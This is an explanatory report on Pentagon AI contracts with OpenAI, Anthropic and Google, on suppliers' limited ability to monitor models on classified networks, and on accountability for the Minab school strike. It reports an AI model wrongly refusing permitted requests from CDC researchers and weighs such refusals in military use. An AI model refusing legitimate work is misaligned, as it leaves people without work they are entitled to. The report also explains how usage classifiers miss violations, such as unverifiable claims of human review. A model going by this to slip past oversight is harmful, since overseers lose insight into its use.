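The ban applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The standard in American policy, under Directive 3000.09, is human judgment rather than human control, so a government lawyer could argue that policy seldom requires human control. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the parties must have meant something by the phrase and probably had the directive in mind. The published text does not settle which reading is correct.

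Policy can also change. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. The published clause only partly supports this. Its sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but its sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The difference could soon matter because the Pentagon is under orders to update the directive. Unpublished parts of the contract may resolve the ambiguity.

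The second limit is that the model will not "assume other high-stakes decisions" that require a human's approval under the same laws and policies. Assuming a decision means taking it over from the person who would otherwise make it. The clause does not define "high-stakes", but a commander's approval of an attack should qualify. An analyst's choice of which 50 of 10,000 detections to examine probably would not, because no rule requires a person to approve each exclusion.

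| Use of the model | Does the clause forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Ranking 40 fuel sites by importance | No |
| Recommending a strike on Tuesday night | No |
| Supplying a list that a commander approves without reading the evidence | Not directly |
| Giving the approval that policy reserves for the commander | Yes |
| Directing armed drones alone where policy requires human control | Yes |
| Directing armed drones alone where policy does not require it | No |

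The third case might still breach the contract if the law of war required the commander to check more, because the clause permits only lawful purposes. But then the law would set the limit, and the contract would add only OpenAI's right to end the agreement.

So the clause forbids the Pentagon from replacing a required approval with a model, but lets the model do almost everything leading up to it. OpenAI's later statements are consistent with this reading. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July, under which companies like OpenAI are there to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". If a model settles which depot to strike and an officer signs the form, the model has taken part in the decision but has not made it alone.

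Anthropic's terms on targeting were similar. Neither of its two restrictions, as the court order describes them, mentions nominating or ranking targets. If Claude did help rank targets in Iran, as two unnamed sources told The Washington Post, that alone would not have broken either restriction. The companies differed over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but both were willing to let their models advise on whom and what to attack.

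### What is known of the other contracts

None of the eight companies that the Pentagon cleared for classified networks in May 2026 appears to have published its full contract. OpenAI has released the most, but only a few paragraphs. Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so the other companies' contracts probably also allow any lawful use, but this is an inference from the order.

The Information reported in April 2026 that a contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". By its account, the contract states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "including target selection", without appropriate human oversight and control. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

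If that report is accurate, Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it includes target selection. It otherwise looks weaker, because it uses "should not" rather than OpenAI's "will not", and because Google has agreed to change its filters, while OpenAI claims to control its own. Axios reported in February that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

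There is no comparable detail about Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, NVIDIA or Reflection. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run data centres, while NVIDIA and Reflection develop models that customers can download. If the Pentagon runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the company that supplied it has no way to monitor how it is used, whatever the contract forbids.

### What a supplier can reach on a classified network

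The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude after handing it over, although Michael's memo had warned that the model might contain "backdoors" through which the company could interfere with it. The company also cannot see what military users type. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

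Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, but the government did not rebut it and relied on his description of the testing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) confirms that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". The company could not enforce them technically or see directly whether users kept to them, and it had no logs of its own to consult. This may explain why an Anthropic executive raised Claude's role in an operation when talking to a contractor. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Accounts of what the executive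 said differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms, whereas the California court found that somebody had only "questioned" a use.

A supplier still influences how a model behaves, because it trains the model before delivery. The appeals court relied on this, reasoning that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic will shape how they behave. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing.

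Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, testers who try 10,000 typical requests have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no refusals. With 30,000 requests, the chance falls to 5 per cent. This limit on testing applies to any supplier's model, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models.

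| Question | Claude Gov, as the California court found | OpenAI's models, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier read prompts? | No | Not specified |
| Can it change safeguards during use? | No | Yes, it runs and updates classifiers |
| Can it switch the model off? | No | Not specified |
| Does it shape the next version? | Yes | Yes |

Michael cited Anthropic's supposed ability to "alter system guardrails" as a reason to exclude the company, yet OpenAI claims full control over its own safeguards while the Pentagon uses its models. If OpenAI's claim is right, the Pentagon has accepted a power at OpenAI that it called a threat at Anthropic. The Pentagon may trust OpenAI more, or OpenAI may have less control inside a classified network than its announcement suggests. No court has examined how much control OpenAI has there.

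### What a classifier can flag

OpenAI claims that its cloud deployment lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running classifiers. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a request or an answer is to belong to a forbidden category. It can run inside a classified network and block or flag text without any employee reading it.

Some breaches would leave clear traces. If requests arrive every second around the clock, each with a camera image and a demand for coordinates, the user is probably a machine. A request to match a list of American names with phone locations would also be fairly easy to spot. OpenAI's agreement excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. A supplier could check for breaches of that limit by looking at a list of accounts.

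A classifier cannot detect whether a human reviewed a target. Suppose two officers each ask a model to rank 40 fuel sites and receive the same list. One spends half an hour on each of the top ten, while the other approves all ten in a minute. Even a perfect classifier would give both officers the same score, because the requests and answers are identical and the review happens afterward. An officer could also type that a colleague had checked every site, but the classifier could not verify that claim.

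Field's unnamed source made this objection in The Verge, and it holds regardless of who the source was. Amodei went further, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that The Information published and the government later cited in court. He was writing about a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business, so his opinion adds little to the argument.

The evidence a supplier would need is in other software. The program that displays the target folder could record which photographs the officer opened and for how long, although these records would show only that a photograph was on the screen. They belong to the armed forces or to a company such as Palantir, and OpenAI has not said that it can see them.

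The volume of requests also makes violations hard to monitor. Suppose a military network handles 100,000 requests about targets in a day and ten of them break the rules. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper requests would produce nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours, which is a 12-hour shift for each of seven people with security clearance. The company could reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but it would then miss more of the ten violations.

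OpenAI could therefore detect some uses of its models to steer weapons, which a supplier that sees nothing could not do. But it cannot verify that no forbidden use occurs. Whether its own clause forbids a use depends partly on what Pentagon policy requires for that weapon, and a classifier cannot determine this from a request for coordinates.

### Cleared engineers and the end of a contract

OpenAI also promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". These people can notice things that a classifier cannot detect. For example, an engineer who sits with a targeting team for a week might notice that nobody opens the photographs, and could suggest that the software require the team to open them.

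The phrase "in the loop" does not imply that OpenAI's people approve strikes. If they did, the company would have the operational role that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking. OpenAI has not published how many of them there are, which rooms they may enter or whether they can stop a use they object to. Secrecy rules also limit whom they can tell about a breach. An engineer may be unable to describe one to a chief executive who lacks the right clearance, and would then have to take it to the Pentagon's own lawyers or inspectors.

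OpenAI's last resort is to end the contract if the Pentagon violates it, but it must first learn of the violation and be able to prove it. Termination is also slow. In February Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during that time. The Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, about seven months after the break. If a supplier ended its contract over an unlawful strike, the military could still use its model for the next few hundred strikes. The government could also invoke the Defense Production Act against the supplier, as Hegseth had already threatened to do.

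### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft has described a limit on what it can learn about military customers. In May 2025, after protests by its employees, the company said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

In August the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Sources from the unit told the reporters that intelligence from the calls had helped identify bombing targets in Gaza.

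Microsoft began a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence to support parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers had worked from Microsoft's business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and had not looked at the customer's data. The company disabled some storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry but kept other contracts, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that the unit had by then moved the recordings out of the Netherlands.

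Microsoft's records showed how much storage its customer had bought and where, but not that the storage held phone calls. Microsoft learned this only through journalists with sources inside the unit. It could then act within weeks because it was providing a continuing service on its own equipment, but the customer could take the data elsewhere.

This case was easier for a supplier to check than one on a classified American network would be. The recordings were on a commercial cloud in Europe, where Microsoft's ordinary staff could read the bills, and mass storage leaves a large trace. A model that ranks 40 fuel sites may use no more computing power than one that summarises 40 supply reports, so the supplier could not tell them apart from the bill. Cleared Microsoft staff who run the Pentagon's Secret cloud may be closer to the work than their colleagues in Europe were, but they are much less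 free to talk to reporters.

### A safeguard or a private veto

Hegseth's objection to supplier limits is partly about democracy. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company, so a contractor that decides which lawful operations it will support takes a small share of the power that belongs to elected leaders. Anthropic accepted the principle, and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

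Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" to get an exception to a red line. The California court found no evidence that the company had sought any role beyond its usage terms. If the conversation went as Michael described, though, his alarm was reasonable on practical grounds, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to approve an exception.

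A model can also refuse a request without anyone at the company being involved. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, but a military headquarters might meet a similar refusal when it urgently needs an estimate of civilian deaths before a strike. Staff who can still make the estimate by hand would lose some time, while those who have lost that skill might have to cancel the strike or go ahead without an estimate. According to Steptoe, the appeals court found the Pentagon's fear of such refusals reasonable.

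There is a strong case for the limits too. The law leaves gaps. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, and Pentagon officials can waive the reviews of autonomous weapons. Suppliers also know things about their products that buyers do not. Amodei described his proposals as based on how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A supplier that sets limits on this basis resembles a crane manufacturer that states a maximum load, which is not a veto over what gets built. The comparison fits the limit on autonomous weapons, which rested on reliability. It fits the limit on surveillance less well, because that limit was mainly a judgment about what the law ought to forbid, and engineers have no special authority on that question.

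Both objections are weakest against limits that the buyer knows before signing. The Pentagon can read them, test the model and, if it dislikes the terms, buy a different one, which the California court stressed it is free to do. A limit that takes effect during an operation is much harder to defend, whether it comes from a phone call, a remote switch or an untested refusal by the model. On this view, Anthropic's two written prohibitions were legitimate, but a right to approve exceptions hour by hour would not have been. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, so not all veterans of the armed forces regarded the company as a threat.

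Supplier limits are still a fragile safeguard. Eight companies are on the classified networks, so if one refuses, the work goes to a competitor. Companies also change their limits. After leaving Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

The appeals court's ruling further weakens suppliers' limits. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being "designated a national security threat". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* concludes that the government might now use the 2018 law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that this gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power"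 over contractors. The government can reply that it excluded one company for refusing one essential term. But a supplier considering whether to enforce a limit must now weigh the risk of losing all its defence business, including sales through other contractors.

Legislation would not depend on a company's willingness to enforce its own rules or its ability to see what happens on the network. If the law required a record of what each reviewer saw, Congress could also let inspectors with security clearances read it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI but has not specified which uses.

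## Who is accountable when a remote tool contributes to an unlawful attack

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American air campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They said two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, and the intelligence on the site was years out of date. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and that it had a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system not connected to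 the main database that targeting staff use, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Besides these officials, two inquiries support the case for American responsibility. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

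The number of dead is less certain, because most counts come from Iranian authorities, though the school was a civilian building whichever count is right. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the total from Minab's prosecutor as 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and other accounts exceed 170. Bloomberg counted more than 150, at least 123 of them children. The UN mission attributed 178 deaths to two strikes, including 22 deaths in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. This matches the prosecutor's total but is weak confirmation, because the mission may have adopted that figure. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any total.

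The timing of the missiles could matter more. A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. No official account has confirmed that interval, but if it is correct, commanders may have had time to call off the second missile.

Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal investigation. The military also assesses bomb damage in three phases. CNN reported in July that staff had finished the first two within a week, but that the Pentagon had never authorised the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally examine all the available information. The details come from *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon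 delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* confirms that CNN reported a delay.

Officials told Bloomberg that the general's investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December.

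### Whether AI contributed

Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described two ways Maven may have contributed. First, staff entered the Minab site into the software with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Second, some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

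Experiments on automation bias usually test whether people accept a wrong answer from a machine. The staff at Central Command may have made a different mistake by treating the absence of a warning as proof that the software had checked the record.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people and outdated data. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because the error was in the database before anyone opened Maven. Claude's part, if it had one, is unknown. In Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that Claude did not draw up target lists, but two sources told The Washington Post that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets. The Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny to Futurism that AI had any role in the strike.

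If Maven's ranking put the school on the first day's list and nobody weighed that choice on other grounds, the software took part in selecting the target. It may still not have changed the outcome, since staff working by hand from the same database might have chosen the school too. But working by hand would have taken longer, giving someone more chance to look at a recent photograph.

According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission found that American forces had acted on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, somebody probably had a current reason for choosing this building. In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, the site may have been an old entry on the list that nobody had looked at closely. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest that different people made different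 mistakes.

### The records that would settle it

To establish what the software contributed, investigators would need at least six kinds of record.

| Record | What it would show about Minab |
|---|---|
| Source data and their dates | Which images and database entries the target folder contained, and when anyone last checked them |
| Software and model versions | Which version of Maven ran, and which language model, if any |
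| Prompts and settings | Whether staff asked for Guard sites, for first-day targets or for something else |
| Outputs | Where the school came in the ranking, and what the screen displayed about it |
| Edits | Whether a person moved the site up the list or changed its description |
| Approvals and times | Who validated and approved the target, which files they opened and for how long |

These records are unlikely to be in one place. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data, Central Command approved the strike, and a software or cloud company may hold some of the logs. Investigators would also have to check that the logs' clocks agree. If the approval log runs two minutes slow, an approval given at 14:06 is recorded as 14:04, before the officer received the recommendation at 14:05.

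The version matters because Palantir has changed Maven since the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. If investigators ran the Minab file through today's version, they might see a warning that nobody saw in February. A language model can also answer the same question differently the second time, so the stored output is better evidence than a new run.

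Even perfect logs from Maven would leave out the analyst's 2019 remark, because it was in an unconnected system. Investigators therefore need to find out what others in the organisation knew, as well as what appeared on the screen.

### The operator and the commander

Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person normally has to act with intent and knowledge to be guilty of a war crime. An officer who sincerely believes that a school is a naval headquarters does not intend to attack a school. Article 32 of the statute excuses a mistake of fact if it means that the person lacked the required state of mind, and its text does not require the mistake to be reasonable. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, so it has no automatic jurisdiction over Minab.

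Some courts have accepted less than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in its trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. The mission on Iran also relied on recklessness, concluding that the United States had struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

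The outcome of a case can depend on whether an officer was negligent or reckless. An officer who saw only a label and a set of coordinates was at most negligent. If he also saw a football pitch in a photograph of the site and approved the strike without asking about it, he may have been reckless. Software that summarises a target folder can mean that more officers are at most negligent, because they never see the detail that would have made them doubt the target.

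At Minab, several people may each have held only part of the relevant knowledge. The analyst in 2019 knew the site had changed but did not plan the attack. The planners may have trusted the database and expected Maven to catch old entries. A lawyer would have relied on the planners' folder, and the commander on all of them. The mission could attribute awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court would need to find that a particular person knew of the risk and helped carry out the attack.

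A large target list can also make it harder to hold a commander accountable for a single strike. Suppose he approves 1,000 targets from a process that he knows is right 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, he can be more than 99.99 per cent sure that at least one target is wrong, but he can also be 99 per cent sure that each target is right. A court that tries him for one strike will probably ask what he believed about that target, and his near-certainty that the list contained an error may not count. The same would be true of a list that people compiled by hand, but software makes such lists quicker to produce.

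Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. The Rome Statute requires that he had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. However, the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and Maven is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, the doctrine does not apply, although he can still be guilty for his own orders.

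A mistake can be an offence under military law. American service members can face trial for dereliction of duty through simple neglect. In practice, the consequences tend to be lighter than a trial. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but charged none with a crime. Its investigators concluded that unintentional errors did not amount to a war crime.

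### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, including when they exceed their orders. This long-standing rule appears in Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility. The rule applies whether the forces chose a target with a map or with a model in a distant data centre, because using either is the state's own conduct.

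State responsibility depends on whether the state broke an obligation, in this case the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. It does not require proof that an individual had a guilty mind. A state that has taken every feasible precaution may escape responsibility for an honest error. That defence looks hard to make for Minab, where commercial satellite images had shown the changes for years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

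State responsibility is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, and the mission's report is not binding. States can still settle. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the court, and in 1996 the two governments settled for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the victims' families. The United States did not admit liability.

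### The supplier and its staff

A supplier's employee can be an accomplice to a war crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, who ran a pest-control firm, for supplying poison gas to concentration camps when they knew its purpose. Later tribunals have generally required that the assistance had a substantial effect on the crime and that the person who gave it knew it would help. The Rome Statute is stricter, because the accomplice must act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. It also covers only individuals, so the International Criminal Court could not try a company such as Palantir, although some national courts can try companies.

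On either standard, a supplier does not know about a particular unlawful strike just because it knows that its customer is at war. Complicity also requires a crime, so if every officer at Central Command made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for a supplier to be complicit in.

The knowledge requirement gives suppliers a reason not to monitor how their tools are used. The California court found that Anthropic cannot read what military users type, which makes it very hard to prove that the company knew about a particular target. A supplier that inspects more of the traffic might prevent some abuses, but its staff could also acquire the knowledge that makes them accomplices. Some legal systems treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, which reduces but does not remove the incentive not to look.

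Contracts offer victims little recourse. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven, and that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract. The Pentagon might have a claim if the software failed to do something Palantir had promised, but the families in Minab are not parties to the contract.

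The families could try to sue for negligence. Relatives of the Flight 655 victims did so, suing the United States and several companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars negligence suits over combat activities in wartime, and the court extended that protection to the manufacturers. Courts have since disagreed about how far the protection extends, especially where a contractor has broken its own instructions.

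A separate rule protects companies that build military equipment to a government-approved design, provided they warn the government of dangers that they know about and it does not. If Palantir's engineers had known that officers were relying on a check that Maven did not perform, a court might ask why they had not warned the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that they knew. Maven's new function is also weak evidence of earlier fault. American courts generally do not admit later improvements as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them.

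Suppliers' staff face another legal question, which concerns their safety more than their guilt. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions, all of which must be met:

- The act is likely to harm an enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- The act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
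- The person acts in support of one side and against another.

An engineer who trains a general language model in California does not meet the second condition, because too many steps separate the training from any strike. Palantir employees at Central Command's headquarters in Tampa keep the software running. Their work is closer to a strike but probably still too general. If one of them adjusted the ranking of that night's targets at an officer's request, she would probably meet all three conditions. The United States rejects parts of the ICRC's test and might draw the line elsewhere. An enemy could lawfully attack this Palantir employee while she did this work, and could prosecute her under its own law if it captured her, because civilians lack soldiers' immunity for lawful acts of war. Her participation would not in itself be a war crime.

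### The country that hosts the data centre

American rules generally keep military cloud data on US territory or Pentagon premises, so classified American work seldom involves a host country. A host country is more likely to be involved when a force rents computing abroad, as the Israeli unit did when it stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

Article 16 of the 2001 articles makes a state responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if the helper knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the helper did it. The commission's commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act, though lawyers dispute whether this is a separate requirement. A government that merely allows a company to run a commercial data centre would rarely meet these conditions, because it does not know what the customers compute.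 A government that provides land and guards for a military data centre, and continues after credible reports that the centre's systems select schools as targets, would be much more likely to meet them.

A host country that is not a party to the war must also follow the law of neutrality. Under the fifth Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral country need not stop warring states from using public telegraph or telephone cables on its territory, as long as it treats both sides alike. But it must not let them set up their own stations there to communicate with their forces. Neither rule fits a data centre well. A commercial cloud open to everyone resembles a public cable, except that a cable only carries messages, while a model running in the cloud can produce a list of targets. A separate facility that serves one army is closer to the forbidden station.

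### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

To be a lawful target, an object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs a model for choosing the day's targets could easily meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet if the operator can move the work elsewhere within minutes, and an attacker gains less from destroying one copy of a service when there are more copies.

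The facility may also store hospital records or process bank payments, and an attacker must count the foreseeable harm to civilians who depend on these services and to the technicians inside. A cyber operation that disabled only the military system might achieve the same result with less harm. Warring states must keep military objectives apart from civilians as far as feasible. The Pentagon requires separate equipment at the Secret level for security reasons, but this also helps with that separation. A military contract does not make a company's other data centres targets, because the test applies to each facility and its use.

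### Lawyers, inspectors and Congress

Additional Protocol I requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders. A lawyer can prevent an unlawful order, but relies on the facts in the folder. If the folder identifies the school as a Guard headquarters and contains no recent image, the lawyer will probably approve the strike. A lawyer who asks for the date of every source is a more useful safeguard, if he has the time and standing to insist. The impeachment resolution against Hegseth, which DeCamp quotes, accuses him of removing the most senior military lawyers before the strike.

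The Pentagon also had staff who specialised in preventing civilian harm. The Biden administration had expanded their work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. According to Bloomberg's sources, Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten to one. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take ten people 50 hours each, or one person 500 hours. None of these staff reviewed the Minab site, but the cuts were only part of the reason. Officials had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have identified the school.

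Oversight of the software itself is also weak. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this oversight in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible-AI division had only three of its ten staff by then, or one person for every 126 uses. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

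ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, though its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering.

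The auditors also surveyed officials about ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. GAO selected the ten projects, so these figures cannot be extrapolated to all 378. The responsible-AI division does not approve targets, and the findings do not show that more staff would have saved the school. The answers on monitoring are still troubling, because monitoring might reveal that officers expect the software to make a check that it does not make.

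The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified records, so that office is better placed than a supplier or a journalist to compare the logs with what officers remember. Its inspectors can recommend changes and refer cases to prosecutors, but they cannot convict anyone.

Congress can demand documents and testimony. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the Minab report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The House wording is weak because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way.

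In November the House voted 211 to 204 to send the impeachment resolution to a committee, effectively ending it, according to CBS News' *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*. The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026) notes that the Democrats, whose leaders supported impeachment, take control of both chambers in January. Removing Hegseth would still require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Impeachment would also do little to establish what happened between the analyst's remark in 2019 and the order to fire, so a committee with subpoena power and staff with security clearances may be more useful.

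### Whether there is an accountability gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 article "Killer Robots" that nobody could fairly be held responsible for war crimes committed by a truly autonomous weapon. Its programmers could not predict what it would do, its commander could not control it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The argument is harder to apply to decision support, because a person approves the strike, but a version of it still holds. If each person reasonably relies on a colleague or a program, an attack that no informed person would have approved can go ahead without anyone having the guilty mind that a crime requires.

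Officers often say that the commander is always responsible. He decides whether to use the tool, how many targets to attack in a day and how many people review them, and no law transfers these duties to software. Navies apply this principle strictly. A captain whose ship runs aground may lose his command even if he was asleep while someone else steered.

The reply is right that a commander must answer for what happened, but that duty does not make him guilty of a crime. A force can relieve an officer without proving intent, but a court that imprisoned him for a war crime without that proof would be punishing him for his position. Someone also has to enforce the rule. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered the investigation into his own command's strike. An outside general leads it, but the findings remain secret. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced any discipline.

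Kunduz and Flight 655 show that the gap in criminal accountability is much older than Maven. It is partly deliberate, because states do not want to treat every honest error in battle as a war crime. AI tools can widen the gap by adding companies and programs that each officer may assume have done the checking. They could also narrow it, since software can record who saw what far more precisely than a meeting around a paper map. The outcome depends largely on whether forces keep the records and let independent investigators read them. A commander could also name one officer who must confirm the age of the evidence for each target, so that nobody assumes Maven has done it.

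The Minab strike also makes it harder for future commanders to plead ignorance. In February an officer might honestly have believed that Maven would flag old intelligence. Since Bloomberg's report, a commander who orders another day of 1,000 strikes without finding out what the software checks would have more difficulty denying awareness of a substantial risk. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would still need evidence of what the commander had read and been told before giving the order.
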